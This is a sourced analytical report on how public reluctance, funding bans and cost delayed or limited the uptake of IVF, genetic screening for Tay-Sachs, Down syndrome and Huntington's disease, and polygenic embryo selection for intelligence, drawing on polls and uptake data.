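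Religious authority had limited influence on attitudes to IVF. The Roman Catholic Church had opposed it since the 1950s, according to Time's *To Fool or Not with Mother Nature*, but 56% of American Catholics told Gallup they favoured it, compared with 61% of Protestants. Regular worship made more difference than denomination. People who had been to church in the past week split 44% to 44% on whether they would use IVF, while others were willing by 59% to 31%. When the Vatican condemned artificial reproduction again in 1987, not all Catholics obeyed. Orth, in *Is There a Wrong Way to Make Babies?*, interviewed a devout woman who felt betrayed and was close to leaving the Church, and another who fully supported the ruling and had adopted two children.

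### What opponents stopped

Before 1978 the active opponents were mostly doctors, officials and ethicists. The sociologist Bernard Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board that the early debate stayed within "small and knowledgeable elites" and did little to make the public aware of the issue. Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist, attacked work on IVF in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1971. Kass (1979) recalls concluding a year later that it would be foolish to acquire and use such powers. The American Medical Association's journal published similar criticism by the theologian Paul Ramsey, along with an editorial opposing further work in humans. The association also called for a moratorium.

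LeRoy Walters surveyed the ethical literature for the board and found that writers most often discussed the risk to the child, followed by the moral status of the embryo. Healthy births could resolve the objection about risk but not the one about embryos, because a clinic that fertilises several eggs may discard some of the embryos even when the treatment works.

Edwards and his partner, the surgeon Patrick Steptoe, applied to Britain's Medical Research Council for long-term funding in February 1971. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* recounts that they aimed to relieve infertility and eventually to avert the birth of children with certain inherited disorders. The council turned them down two months later. The biographical article *Robert Edwards* describes the refusal as part of a pattern of hostility from scientists and doctors that lasted 10 to 15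 years. *From "Frankenstein" to Families*, published by e184, a fertility company with an interest in the story, quotes Edwards as remembering a belief on the committee "that infertility should not be treated because the world was overpopulated". If he remembered correctly, this was reluctance in the strict sense.

Other sceptics thought IVF would fail. The obituary *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)* recounts a 1974 congress at which Edwards showed photographs of cultured embryos and an eminent Cambridge professor remarked, "they're all dead". The Ford Foundation stopped supporting Edwards after its scientific advisers judged other research more promising. Barber, who had inspected the laboratory for the foundation in 1973, was clear that ethics played no part in the decision.

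Private donors, chiefly the Californian heiress Lillian Lincoln Howell, paid for the work to continue, and Edwards kept travelling between Cambridge and Steptoe's hospital in Oldham. Walters quotes an estimate that the team lost about 200 transferred embryos before the Browns' success. The council's refusal delayed the first birth by at most the seven years from 1971 to 1978, and probably by much less, since treatment continued and much of the difficulty was biological. A delay of one to three years is a reasonable guess, though nobody can check it.

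In the United States, abortion politics held back IVF research. According to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR*, Congress imposed a moratorium in 1974 on federally funded clinical research on embryos and embryonic tissue, under pressure from groups that had mobilised after the Supreme Court legalised abortion. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, then appointed the 13-member Ethics Advisory Board to hold hearings around the country. Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) reported that the board had found IVF research ethically acceptable and that federal money might follow. No federal money followed. The board lapsed in 1980, and since the rules required its approval for any grant, officials could block the research by not appointing a new one. By the mid-1980s four successive health secretaries had refused to address the issue, as Time's *The New Origins of Life* reported,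 and the head of pregnancy research at the National Institutes of Health had resigned in frustration. Federal grants paid for 85% of American biomedical research at the time.

The first American IVF baby was born on 28 December 1981 at a private programme in Norfolk, Virginia, three years and five months after Louise Brown. Australia, which had no such funding ban, had its first in June 1980. The 18 months between the Australian and American births are a rough upper limit on how long the ban delayed the first American birth, because other differences between the two countries may have contributed to the gap. The ban may have done more harm later, since IVF might have worked better sooner if federally funded laboratories had studied embryo culture throughout the 1980s.

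### Approval after the births

Australia has the best record of public opinion after IVF treatment began. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 national surveys of about 1,000 people each, conducted between July 1981 and November 2001. In every survey, respondents said whether they approved of "the test-tube baby method or IVF program" for married couples who could not have children. Approval rose from 77% in the first survey to 86% in the last.

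The rise was modest and uneven. Approval fell by eight points in the first year, and Kovacs and colleagues suggest that publicity about discarded embryos may have been the cause. The average for 1982 to 1997 was 74.8%, slightly below the first reading. The series began after the first births, so it cannot show what Australians thought beforehand. It does show that a large majority approved of IVF almost from the start, and that approval was only nine points higher after 20 years of experience.

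Attitudes to some less conventional uses changed more. Approval of donor sperm for lesbian women rose from 7% in 1993 to 31% in 2000, and approval of donating spare embryos to other couples rose from 45% in 1982 to 65% in 1993. Support for surrogacy was 32% in 1982. In 1993, 53% accepted unpaid surrogacy, but only 30% accepted paid surrogacy.

American opposition also appears to have shrunk, although the surveys asked different questions. In 1978, 27% of Americans opposed IVF as unnatural. In 2013, 12% told the Pew Research Center that it was morally wrong, according to The Conversation, and 6% said the same in the 2022 survey by Meyer and colleagues.

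### How far use has spread

Kiefer reports that more than a million IVF children had been born worldwide by 2003, and the company e184 now puts the total above ten million. The company also reports that assisted reproduction accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2022 and more than 5% in many European countries. The share is about one birth in twenty in Israel and about one in ten in Denmark, though the Danish figure includes artificial insemination, which is simpler and cheaper than IVF.

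Most couples have no use for IVF, so its 2.6% share of births after 44 years does not necessarily mean that it spread slowly. In the Harris survey, 28% of women had at some time had trouble conceiving or been warned to expect it, and only 7% had been told that they could not have a baby. Many of the others would have conceived without IVF, so it would account for only a small share of births even if nobody objected to it.

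The treatment also failed more often than it worked. According to Kiefer, couples had about a one in four chance of having a child in 2003, after 25 years of improvement. American women under 35 now have roughly an even chance each time doctors collect their eggs, but the odds fall steeply with age, and by the early forties most attempts with a woman's own eggs fail.

IVF is also expensive. The White House estimated in 2025 that a cycle cost between $12,000 and $25,000. If each cycle has a 50% chance of producing a baby, a patient needs two on average, for a total of $24,000 to $50,000. Many American insurance plans do not cover IVF. Israel pays for treatment until a woman has two children, and Denmark's public health service also covers it, with limits on age and the number of attempts.

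The effect of money is easier to see in Australia. Medicare, its public insurance scheme, has funded IVF specifically since 1990, and by 2001 nearly 2% of Australian babies came from IVF. The United States reached 1.9% in 2017, about 16 years later. Large majorities approved of IVF in both countries, so differences in personal willingness are unlikely to explain much of that lag. Differences in who paid explain it better, although the age at which women have children matters too.

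Early patients do not seem to have been hard to find. The hospital in Oldham faced a bomb threat and the Browns received hate mail, but hundreds of couples wrote to ask for treatment. In the United States, demand grew despite the funding ban, partly because adoption could take years. Time reported that couples at one Catholic adoption agency had to wait seven years for a child.

### The dispute over embryos

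Americans have come to accept IVF but remain divided over discarding the unused embryos. In August 1978, Harris asked women whether doctors should be allowed to fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, and 45% said yes and 40% no. More recently, Gallup asked all adults about destroying frozen embryos created by IVF, and 49% called it morally acceptable and 43% wrong. The questions and samples differ, but the division is nearly the same. According to the Illinois Baptist, 82% of adults in 2024 called IVF itself acceptable, as did 63% of weekly churchgoers.

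That disagreement affected clinics in February 2024, when Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's law on the wrongful death of a minor. Several clinics stopped treatment for fear of lawsuits. Less than three weeks after the ruling, the governor signed a law protecting clinics and patients from such claims, and treatment resumed. The new law left open whether an embryo is legally a child.

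In a poll that June, AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), 62% of adults supported protecting access, including 56% of Republicans. This may explain why the politicians hurried. Only a quarter of adults wanted to outlaw destroying embryos, about a third opposed such a law, and four in ten took neither side. By then IVF also had a constituency, which it had lacked in 1974. In 2018 a third of American adults had used fertility treatment or knew someone who had, according to the Pew Research Center's *A third of U.S. adults say they have used fertility treatments*.

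National politics has since moved towards wider access. President Trump signed an order in February 2025 calling for cheaper IVF, and that October his administration announced an agreement with a drug maker to sell fertility medicines at a discount from 2026. Neither step settles the status of the embryo. Southern Baptists debated a resolution critical of IVF in 2024, and a court in another state could still rule as Alabama's did. A clinic can lower its legal risk by fertilising fewer eggs, but patients then have less chance of a child from each cycle.

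### Years lost, users lost and who refused

Britain's refusal to fund IVF research probably delayed the first birth by one to three years, and by seven at most. Part of that delay came from scientific doubt rather than reluctance. The federal funding ban made American patients wait up to another 18 months. Patients' own reluctance added little or no delay in the early years, when clinic places were scarce. IVF took about 16 years longer to reach about 2% of births in the United States than in Australia, mostly because of cost. Reluctance contributed to that gap only to the extent that objections to IVF, rather than its expense, kept legislators and insurers from paying for it.

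The United States would have nearly twice as many IVF births if it matched Israel's share, a shortfall of about 48% of expected users. Free treatment and an unusually strong wish for children account for much of Israel's lead, so reluctance explains far less than 48%. About a tenth of Americans called IVF morally wrong in 2024. If they all refused it when they needed it, and nobody else did, the loss would be around 10% of users. The loss could be lower, because some opponents change their minds when they cannot conceive, or higher, because some people with no moral objection would still rather adopt. In 1978 the loss may have been closer to 36%, the share who told Gallup they were unwilling to use IVF.

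The refusals with the clearest effects came from a research council, Congress and a succession of health secretaries, all of whom were deciding for other people. Within two weeks of the first birth, most of the public was willing to use IVF, and it may have been more willing beforehand than the 1969 figure suggests. IVF is therefore weak evidence that a hostile public changes its mind, and better evidence that a funding body can delay a treatment most people would accept.

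## Genetic screening for disease: who takes the test and who refuses

Genetic screening gives people information, sometimes bad news, and they then have to decide what to do about it, whereas IVF gives infertile couples something they already want. The share of eligible people who take genetic screening tests ranges from under a fifth to more than nine in ten, even where public health services provide them free.

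Carrier screening looks for gene variants that are harmless to the carrier but could make a child ill. If both parents carry a variant for the same recessive disease, each child has a one in four chance of having it. In amniocentesis, a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus with a needle, and a laboratory checks the fetal chromosomes for disorders. The procedure carries a small risk of miscarriage. Fetal DNA tests check the mother's blood for the same disorders without that risk, but a needle test such as amniocentesis has to confirm a positive result. In embryo testing for single-gene disorders, laboratory staff test a few cells from each IVF embryo, and doctors transfer only embryos without the disease-causing variant. A polygenic score, by contrast, gives only a probability of disease.

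### Tay-Sachs and the communities that organised screening

Tay-Sachs disease destroys a baby's nervous system and usually kills the child between the ages of two and four. It has no effective treatment. About one in 30 Ashkenazi Jews (Jews of central and eastern European descent) is a carrier, according to *Next-generation carrier screening*, so both partners are carriers in about one in 900 Ashkenazi couples.

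Michael Kaback, a paediatrician at Johns Hopkins University, started mass screening for Tay-Sachs disease in 1971. *Tay-Sachs Disease* (Desnick, 2008) attributes its wide acceptance to educating the people at risk and their religious leaders. The first rounds in Baltimore and Washington tested about 7,000 people from a Jewish population of 250,000, according to JTA's *In the Washington Baltimore area tests show that 10 couples*. By 2006, programmes around the world had tested 1.94 million people and found 1,461 couples at risk. *Population-based genetic screening for reproductive counseling* (Kaback, 2000) reports that the incidence of the disease among Jews in the United States and Canada had fallen by more than 90%.

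These programmes did not need everyone to take part. A Brazilian programme had 70% participation, which *The frequency of Tay-Sachs disease causing mutations in the Brazilian Jewish population* describes as good acceptance. In Montreal high schools, 61% of students volunteered for a similar test for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. According to *Genetic Epidemiology and Preventive Healthcare in Multiethnic Societies*, virtually all the carriers identified in Montreal later remembered their status and had their partners tested.

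Early Tay-Sachs screening had little to offer strictly Orthodox Jews. A couple in which both partners were carriers could test each pregnancy and end it if the fetus was affected, but their religion ruled out abortion. Desnick notes that it also ruled out contraception and donor insemination. In 1983 Rabbi Yosef Eckstein, who had lost four children to Tay-Sachs, founded Dor Yeshorim to test people before they marry. Teenagers give blood under a number and never learn whether they are carriers. When a matchmaker proposes a couple, the families phone a hotline with both numbers and hear only whether the two are compatible. The secrecy matters because a known hereditary disease can spoil the marriage prospects of a whole family. *Genetics and genomic medicine in Israel* calls anonymity one of the main reasons for the programme's success.

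Dor Yeshorim (2025) reports testing 44,567 people in 2025 and checking 54,765 proposed couples. It found 756 of the couples incompatible, 72 of them because of Tay-Sachs. The process required a blood sample and a phone call, and nearly 99% of couples got good news. A senior employee estimates that about 95% of ultra-Orthodox Ashkenazi Jews in Israel take the test before agreeing to a match. The head of a leading Sephardic religious college puts the share among ultra-Orthodox Sephardic Jews, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East, at under 10%. But Dor Yeshorim added tests for diseases found among Sephardic Jews only in 2013 and rarely visits their schools, so the difference is weak evidence that they are more reluctant to be tested.

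### Down syndrome in Denmark and the United States

For 20 years from 1973, Danish doctors chose whom to test for Down syndrome mainly by the mother's age. In 2004 the health service began offering every pregnant woman a free screen that combines a blood test with an ultrasound measurement of the fetal neck. Among births in 2009–2012, 91.6% of mothers had taken the screen, and 82.8% of women with a high-risk result went on to a needle test, according to *Parental decisions about prenatal screening and diagnosis among infants with trisomy 21*. Uptake of the screen was 93.9% in 2014.

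The number of Danish children born with Down syndrome halved by 2005 and has since averaged about 33 a year, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Record low numbers of children with Down Syndrome being born* (2020). The number fell to 18 in 2019, which the national registry thought was probably a random fluctuation. Few Danish parents continue a pregnancy after a diagnosis. There were four such births in 2016, according to a letter quoted by Live Action, an American anti-abortion group. In Iceland, 80–85% of pregnant women choose screening, and nearly all those with a confirmed diagnosis end the pregnancy, according to UNRIC's *Declining birth rates of children with Downs Syndrome in the Nordic countries* (2026).

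Attitudes alone probably do not explain the high Danish uptake. *Explaining variation in Down's syndrome screening uptake* compared Denmark with England, where 74% of women had screening, and the Netherlands, where fewer than 30% did. The three countries had similar populations, health systems and abortion laws, but differed in how much women paid for screening on top of ordinary antenatal care. The study concluded that personal values were unlikely to explain the whole gap.

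In the United States about one baby in 700 has Down syndrome, or some 6,000 a year, according to Catholic News Agency (2020). This rate is more than two and a half times Denmark's average since 2005. Some American women decline testing because they would continue the pregnancy whatever the result, and others continue after a diagnosis. *Evaluating pregnancy termination rates for fetal chromosome and single gene disorders* (Herman, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2025) followed 332 women who received a fetal diagnosis at one New Jersey hospital between 2012 and 2023.

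| Diagnosis | Pregnancies | Ended by termination |
|---|---|---|
| Trisomy 18, trisomy 13 or triploidy (usually fatal before or soon after birth) | 58 | 81.0% |
| Down syndrome | 108 | 79.6% |
| Severe or profound single-gene disorder | 36 | 63.9% |
| Sex chromosome abnormality | 25 | 48.0% |
| Mild or moderate single-gene disorder | 9 | 33.3% |
| Small DNA change, probably harmless | 17 | 11.8% |

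New Jersey allows abortion at any stage of pregnancy, so these rates may be higher than in much of the country. An earlier review by Natoli and colleagues put the American average for Down syndrome at 67%, with population-based studies ranging from 61% to 93%. *Has noninvasive prenatal testing impacted termination of pregnancy and live birth rates* notes the reviewers' warning that this average might not apply to the whole country. All these figures leave out women who declined a diagnosis, so they overstate how many pregnant women would end an affected pregnancy. Rates also differ widely between groups. In New Jersey, 71% of couples with a white father ended the pregnancy, compared with 31% of couples with a black father.

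Abortion law also affects how many babies are born with Down syndrome. Chaiken, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Rates of Down Syndrome Diagnosis*, examined 31 million American births from 2011 to 2018. The share of babies with Down syndrome rose faster in states that banned abortion after 20 weeks. These births therefore can't all be attributed to parents' reluctance, because some parents lived in states that had removed the choice.

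### From needles to blood samples

Fetal DNA tests went on sale in 2011. Denmark has offered them since 2013 as an alternative to invasive testing, but only to women whose first screen shows a high risk, according to *Increased nuchal translucency thickness and normal chromosomal microarray*. Danish uptake of screening had already passed 90% before 2013, so the new test cannot explain the high uptake.

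The Netherlands is a better place to look for an effect. In April 2017 a national study called TRIDENT-2 began offering the fetal DNA test to every pregnant woman as a first screen, for about €175. In the first year 42% took it and another 4% chose the older combined screen. Total uptake was therefore 46%, up from under 30%, though more than half of pregnant women still took neither test. Much of the rise is probably because the new test is more accurate and poses no risk to the pregnancy, but publicity around the national launch may also have helped.

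### The disability-rights objection

SPUC's *"Brutal": Only 18 babies with Down's syndrome allowed to be born in Denmark* calls the Danish practice "a brutal and barbaric form of discrimination". SPUC is a British group that opposes all abortion. The disability-rights critique is a separate argument, and some of its best-known advocates, including the blind bioethicist Adrienne Asch, supported abortion rights. Asch argued that parents who end a wanted pregnancy after a prenatal test finds a disability are judging the future child by one trait and ignoring everything else the child would have been. Critics also hold that much of the hardship of disability comes from schools, employers and services that fail to accommodate it. If a health service routinely searches for a condition, people who have it may reasonably conclude that society would prefer them not to exist. Families who continue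 a pregnancy may also find less support as the condition becomes rarer.

Defenders of reproductive choice reply that a woman who decides about her own pregnancy is not judging people already alive. She can support disabled people's rights and still doubt that she could care for a child who may need help for life. They add that withholding the test would not improve schools or services, and would leave her to live with a decision that others made. This reply is strongest where women get balanced information and can easily say no. When more than 90% of women accept a routine offer, some of them may not have weighed the decision.

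Embryo testing lets parents avoid abortion, but Asch's objection still applies because they are selecting against a trait. Some people who oppose abortion also object to embryo testing, because clinics may discard the affected embryos.

### Huntington's disease: intentions and actual tests

Huntington's disease causes involuntary movements, mental decline and psychiatric symptoms, usually from middle age, and is always fatal. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Before a direct test existed, researchers surveyed 155 people at this risk, and 63% said they would take a predictive test even if no treatment was available.

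The first predictive test for Huntington's disease, in 1986, tracked genetic markers near the gene because nobody had yet found the gene. Many relatives had to give blood and undergo neurological examinations, and the result had a 2–4% chance of being misleading. Wexler (1992), in *The Tiresias complex*, reported that both drawbacks discouraged people and expected that demand might well rise once a direct test existed. People therefore avoided testing partly because of the test's technical limits until the gene was found in 1993.

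The direct test became available that year, but few people rushed to take it. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, counted an average of 535 tests a year on British adults at 50% risk from 1994 to 1998, and 362 a year from 1999 to 2014. They estimate that 17.4% of the people at risk took the test over the period. Studies using the same method found 12.3–14.6% in Northern Ireland and 15.4% in the Australian state of Victoria. Other estimates run from 5% to 44.7%, but the highest, from Slovenia, counted only people whom doctors had already identified as at risk. In the United States, 10–15% of people at risk take the test, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019). Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease*,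 put the share who decline at over 75%.

If the 63% was typical of British people at risk, at most 28% of those who intended to take the test did so. By comparison, roughly half of people who intend to exercise or attend cancer screening follow through. Refusals predicted behaviour much better. *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study* cites research in which none of the people who didn't intend to take the Huntington's test later took it.

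*Genetic Testing for Huntington's Declined Due to Lack of Effective Treatments*, by Pena, reports on an American study of people who had chosen not to learn their Huntington's status. In the study, 66% cited the lack of an effective treatment and 66% cited the impossibility of undoing the knowledge. These refusals count as reluctance because the test works, but a treatment could change many of them. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration is due to decide by 1 May 2027 on a gene therapy that could become the first approved treatment to slow the disease. If the agency approves it and testing rises sharply, that will be good evidence that people had declined mainly because they could not act on the result.

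Some people take the test only when they want children. Hensman Moss and colleagues include an account by a 39-year-old man who waited to be tested until he and his partner were ready to start a family. He learned that he had inherited the gene, and the couple are now pursuing IVF with embryo testing. *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington’s Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* describes a study in which more than half of carriers who knew their status had chosen to have children using prenatal or embryo testing, while 35% had decided to have no more children. Those who used neither kind of testing tended to dislike the idea of ending a pregnancy or to hope for a treatment. These carriers had all agreed to a test that most people at risk refuse, so their choices are a poor guide to what the rest would do.

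### Why uptake differs so much

Severity alone does not explain who takes a genetic test. Tay-Sachs and Huntington's are both fatal, but a Tay-Sachs carrier stays healthy and can use the result to protect a child, while a positive Huntington's result predicts an illness that the person cannot prevent. Severity seems to matter more when parents already have a diagnosis and are deciding about a pregnancy, as the New Jersey figures show.

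Routine offers also raise uptake. *Reasons for non-participation in malformation scans in Denmark* reports that attendance at a second-trimester scan, already part of ordinary antenatal care, rose from 61.6% in 2008 to 95.0% in 2014. The Huntington's test requires a person to seek out a specialist clinic and attend counselling. Even small obstacles can matter. *GP-provided couple-based expanded preconception carrier screening in the Dutch general population* reports that 87% of the people studied were inclined to accept carrier screening when family doctors offered it to couples. Among those who declined, 44% had not made a considered decision, and the most common explanation was that "it just had not happened". Stated intentions would therefore have overestimated use of this test, while reluctance was lower than uptake alone would suggest.

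The Huntington's survey overstated later use of the test by a factor of more than three, while the 1969 IVF poll may have understated later use. One possible reason is that people at risk of Huntington's imagined the test ending their uncertainty, but later had to face an appointment at which half of them would learn they carried the mutation.

### Estimated delay and lost users

"Users lost" here measures only how many people don't use the test, not whether they are worse off without it. A family that declines a test and welcomes a child with Down syndrome may be no worse off.

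Tay-Sachs screening began about a year after researchers published the blood test, so reluctance caused almost no delay in most Jewish communities. If Brazilian participation is typical, programmes lost at most 30% of users. Strictly Orthodox communities waited 12 years, from 1971 to 1983, because they refused abortion on religious grounds. That delay ended when Eckstein changed the service, although the rabbis' view of abortion had not changed.

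In Denmark the delay was a few years at most. Between 6% and 8% of women declined screening for Down syndrome, and 17% of those with a high-risk result declined the needle test. If the United States had Denmark's average rate since 2005, about 2,200 babies with Down syndrome would be born there each year, instead of 6,000. The difference of 3,800 is a rough upper limit on the effect of Americans' greater reluctance, because insurance, abortion law and mothers' ages also contribute to it. The clearest refusals are by the 20–33% of American women who continue a pregnancy after a diagnosis.

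Huntington's testing has the largest shortfall. Thirty-three years after the direct test arrived, fewer than half of the people at risk have taken it. An ordinary product that everyone could use would reach half its potential users in about seven years, so the delay is at least 26 years and still growing. In Britain, uptake was about 72% lower than expected from the 63% who said they would take the test. Nearly all the refusals were individual decisions, not the result of a ban or funding dispute. However, some people at risk did not know that a relative had the disease, so reluctance accounts for somewhat less than the full 72%.

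## Embryo selection for intelligence, stimulants and brain implants

More people object to selecting embryos for intelligence than to testing them for Huntington's disease. Parents who test for Huntington's want to spare a child a fatal illness, while those who select for intelligence mostly expect a healthy child anyway and want to improve its prospects, so they have less to gain. American IVF patients have been able to buy embryo selection for intelligence since 2025. Healthy people can also try to raise their own mental ability with stimulant drugs, and some writers expect brain implants to do the same one day.

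### Shulman and Bostrom's case for embryo selection

In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom argued that selecting embryos for intelligence could matter to whole societies, because economic output and scientific progress depend heavily on people's abilities. The gain depends on how much one couple's embryos differ and how many the parents can choose from. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, and Shulman and Bostrom assumed 7.5 points among one couple's embryos. This fits estimates that common genetic variants explain about half of the variance in IQ. About half of that genetic variance occurs within families, which makes a quarter of the total, and 15 × √0.25 = 7.5.

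If a test could measure these differences perfectly, the expected gain from choosing the best of n embryos would be 7.5 × i(n), where i(n) is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the highest of n random draws and the mean. For ten embryos, i is 1.54, so the best embryo's expected gain over a randomly chosen one would be 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, compares this gain with the difference between a clerical and a professional job. The gain would be 4.2 points with two embryos and 18.8 with a hundred, so each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

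Real tests are much less accurate. In 2014 genetic scores predicted only 1% or 2% of the variation in intelligence, according to *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a later simulation of 100,000 families in which choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 6 IQ points. When a person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the scores differ by 8 points on average, so parents couldn't confirm a 6-point gain by testing their child.

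Ordinary selection also reaches only children conceived through IVF, which is one reason Shulman and Bostrom did not expect drastic effects within 50 years. They saw more potential in iterated embryo selection, a technique that did not yet exist. Laboratory staff would extract stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos, turn those cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Several generations of selection would fit into a few years, and EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* puts the possible gain at several standard deviations.

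Iterated selection depends on growing working human sperm and eggs from stem cells. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus initially expected the first birth from such cells by 2036 and later moved their median forecast to 2033. If laboratories began iterated selection in 2033 and ran five rounds of six months each, the first children would be born in about 2036 and turn 25 in 2061. To avoid inbreeding, a laboratory would need either many donors or a good deal of selection against harmful recessive genes. Using many donors would make the child less closely related to the couple raising it, which Shulman and Bostrom thought could reduce the technique's appeal, and couples who refused for that reason would be reluctant in the strict sense.

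The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper* (2013) explains why some people worried about AI took an interest in embryo selection. The institute, where Shulman had been a research fellow, thought iterated selection might raise human intelligence enough to change the odds that the first general AI would be safe. It could not tell whether the odds would improve, because smarter people might handle AI more wisely or might build a dangerous system sooner.

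Shulman and Bostrom recognised that most people disapproved of selecting embryos for intelligence, but they thought opinion could change quickly, as it seemed to do after the first IVF birth. Willingness to use IVF rose sharply between polls in 1969 and 1978, but the real change may have been smaller, because different firms ran the polls and the exact wording of the 1969 question is uncertain. The benefit of selection would also be harder to demonstrate. Louise Brown's birth showed at once that IVF could produce a healthy baby, but no single birth can show that selection added six IQ points, because nobody can compare the child with the one the parents would otherwise have had. Convincing evidence would have to come from comparing many selected children with their unselected siblings, years after the first births.

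### Would parents bother?

One participant in *SRG 4* thought Down syndrome screening was a better precedent than IVF. Screening is fairly simple, and the condition affects a family far more than a few IQ points do, yet many Americans decline the test or continue the pregnancy after a diagnosis. The participant argued that parents who end such pregnancies mostly do so out of fear of how the child would change their own lives. Parents don't have that fear about a somewhat lower IQ, and the benefits of a higher one are uncertain, arrive decades later and go to the child or to society.

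The same participant pointed out that IVF is painful, difficult and expensive, so people who approve of selection may still not use it. Women's opinions would matter most, and in a 2004 survey only about 23% of women approved of selecting for strength or intelligence, compared with about 33% of men. The participant expected that, at most, couples already having IVF would add selection to it. Some of these couples might want a cleverer child but not want to admit it, and clinics could help them by describing the service as preventing problems.

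Others in the discussion disagreed. One replied that a young woman who skips the Down test runs a risk of only about one in 1,000, while selection for intelligence would probably benefit almost any child. Her refusal is therefore weak evidence that she would turn down a likely gain. This is a good explanation for skipping the test, but not for why 20–33% of American women continue a pregnancy after a diagnosis, when the condition is nearly certain. Those women, though, are deciding whether to have an abortion, which choosing among embryos doesn't involve.

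The reply also argued that 28% approval was already a lot, and that companies would describe selection in more appealing terms, such as improving general well-being. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, has since done something similar by inviting parents to "have your best baby", according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. The same service screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts intelligence, so customers can buy the IQ prediction without having to say that they came for it.

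### What people tell pollsters

Americans approve of embryo testing much more for avoiding disease than for selecting strength or intelligence. Bostrom reports that the 2004 survey, by Kalfoglou and colleagues, found 68% approval for avoiding a fatal childhood disease, 58% for avoiding a cancer that begins in adulthood, and 28% for strength or intelligence. EA Forum lists two later surveys, from 2009 and 2015, in which 13% and 19% approved of testing for intelligence. The surveys differ too much to show a trend, but approval of testing for intelligence was well below half in all three.

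The gap remained twenty years later. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 US adults for *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (JAMA Network Open, 2024). About 77% approved of screening embryos for physical health conditions and 72% for psychiatric ones, but only 36% approved for behavioural traits and 30% for physical traits.

Meyer and colleagues surveyed 6,823 Americans in January 2022 to measure willingness to use embryo screening as well as moral approval of it. They randomly assigned each person to answer questions about polygenic embryo screening, gene editing or a preparation course for the SAT, an American college admissions test. All three groups considered a service that would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%, and had to assume that it was free. Those asked about screening or gene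 editing also had to assume that the service was safe and that they were already having IVF.

| Service | No moral objection | Average stated likelihood of use | More than 50% likely to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Embryo screening | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |

The SAT course offered the same benefit as embryo screening at the same price, so comparing the two helps isolate reluctance about screening. Respondents were 26 percentage points less likely to choose screening than the course, a reduction of 38%. Some of that gap may reflect unfamiliarity, or doubts about safety among people who did not believe what the researchers told them. But the benefit's small size cannot explain the gap, because most people asked about the SAT course said they would probably use it for the same improvement in their child's chances.

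The researchers also told half of the respondents that 90% of people in their situation used the service, and the other half that 10% did. The higher figure raised the average likelihood of using embryo screening by only five percentage points. On this evidence, social pressure wouldn't be enough to make adoption accelerate. But living among selected children might affect parents more than reading a number in a survey, especially if they fear that their own child will fall behind.

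In the 2004 survey, approval was about 10 percentage points lower among the richest respondents than the poorest, and about 5 points lower among the most educated than the least, according to the participant in *SRG 4*. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite pattern for education. Graduates said they were 48% likely to use screening, on average, compared with 40% for people without a bachelor's degree. Respondents under 35, who are more likely to be planning children, also averaged 48%. The surveys' different questions may explain the reversal on education, since graduates probably care more about getting a child into a good college than about strength. If graduates are now keener, the people most able to pay for selection are also the most willing to use it, which could widen existing inequalities.

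Meyer and colleagues note that their results do not apply to people who would have to start IVF to select an embryo. Nearly all prospective parents are in this group.

### Companies, prices and rules in 2026

The first companies to sell polygenic embryo tests, Genomic Prediction and Orchid Health, screened only for disease. They refused to predict traits such as height or IQ, although *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* calls those predictions trivial extensions of their technology. Genomic Prediction had been selling disease scores since about 2019, and Nucleus began selling trait predictions for embryos in 2025, so the refusal delayed the product by up to six years. The delay probably affected children less than its length suggests, because polygenic scores for IQ were less accurate in 2019.

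Orchid still calculates only health risks, while Herasight, a North Carolina company, also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ, according to WAER (2026), a public radio station. *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies' Eye Color and IQ* (Small, 2026) reports that companies charge up to $50,000. Herasight's standard product costs that much, according to a comment in *the practical guide to superbabies 3*, an online discussion. The company's health-only version, which leaves out IQ, costs about $20,000. The number of customers who pay the extra $30,000 would be better evidence of demand than any poll, though the more expensive product may also appeal to them for other reasons.

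These prices exclude IVF itself, which Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poorer Americans, does not cover, according to Live Science (2026). An IVF patient who pays $50,000 for an expected gain of six points spends about $8,300 per point. A fertile couple would have to pay for IVF as well. If they needed two cycles at $12,000 to $25,000 each, they would spend $12,000 to $17,000 per point in total, and the woman would have to go through hormone injections and egg collection.

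Few people have bought the service so far. Herasight had screened "hundreds of embryos" by March 2026, according to Eurofertile's consumer guide *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026). Even 1,000 embryos, at ten per family, would come from only 100 families, while the United States has roughly 94,000 IVF births a year. In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, who has worked for Herasight, discusses why most parents do not simply pick the embryo with the highest IQ score. They also consider disease risk, and selecting for several traits reduces the gain on each.

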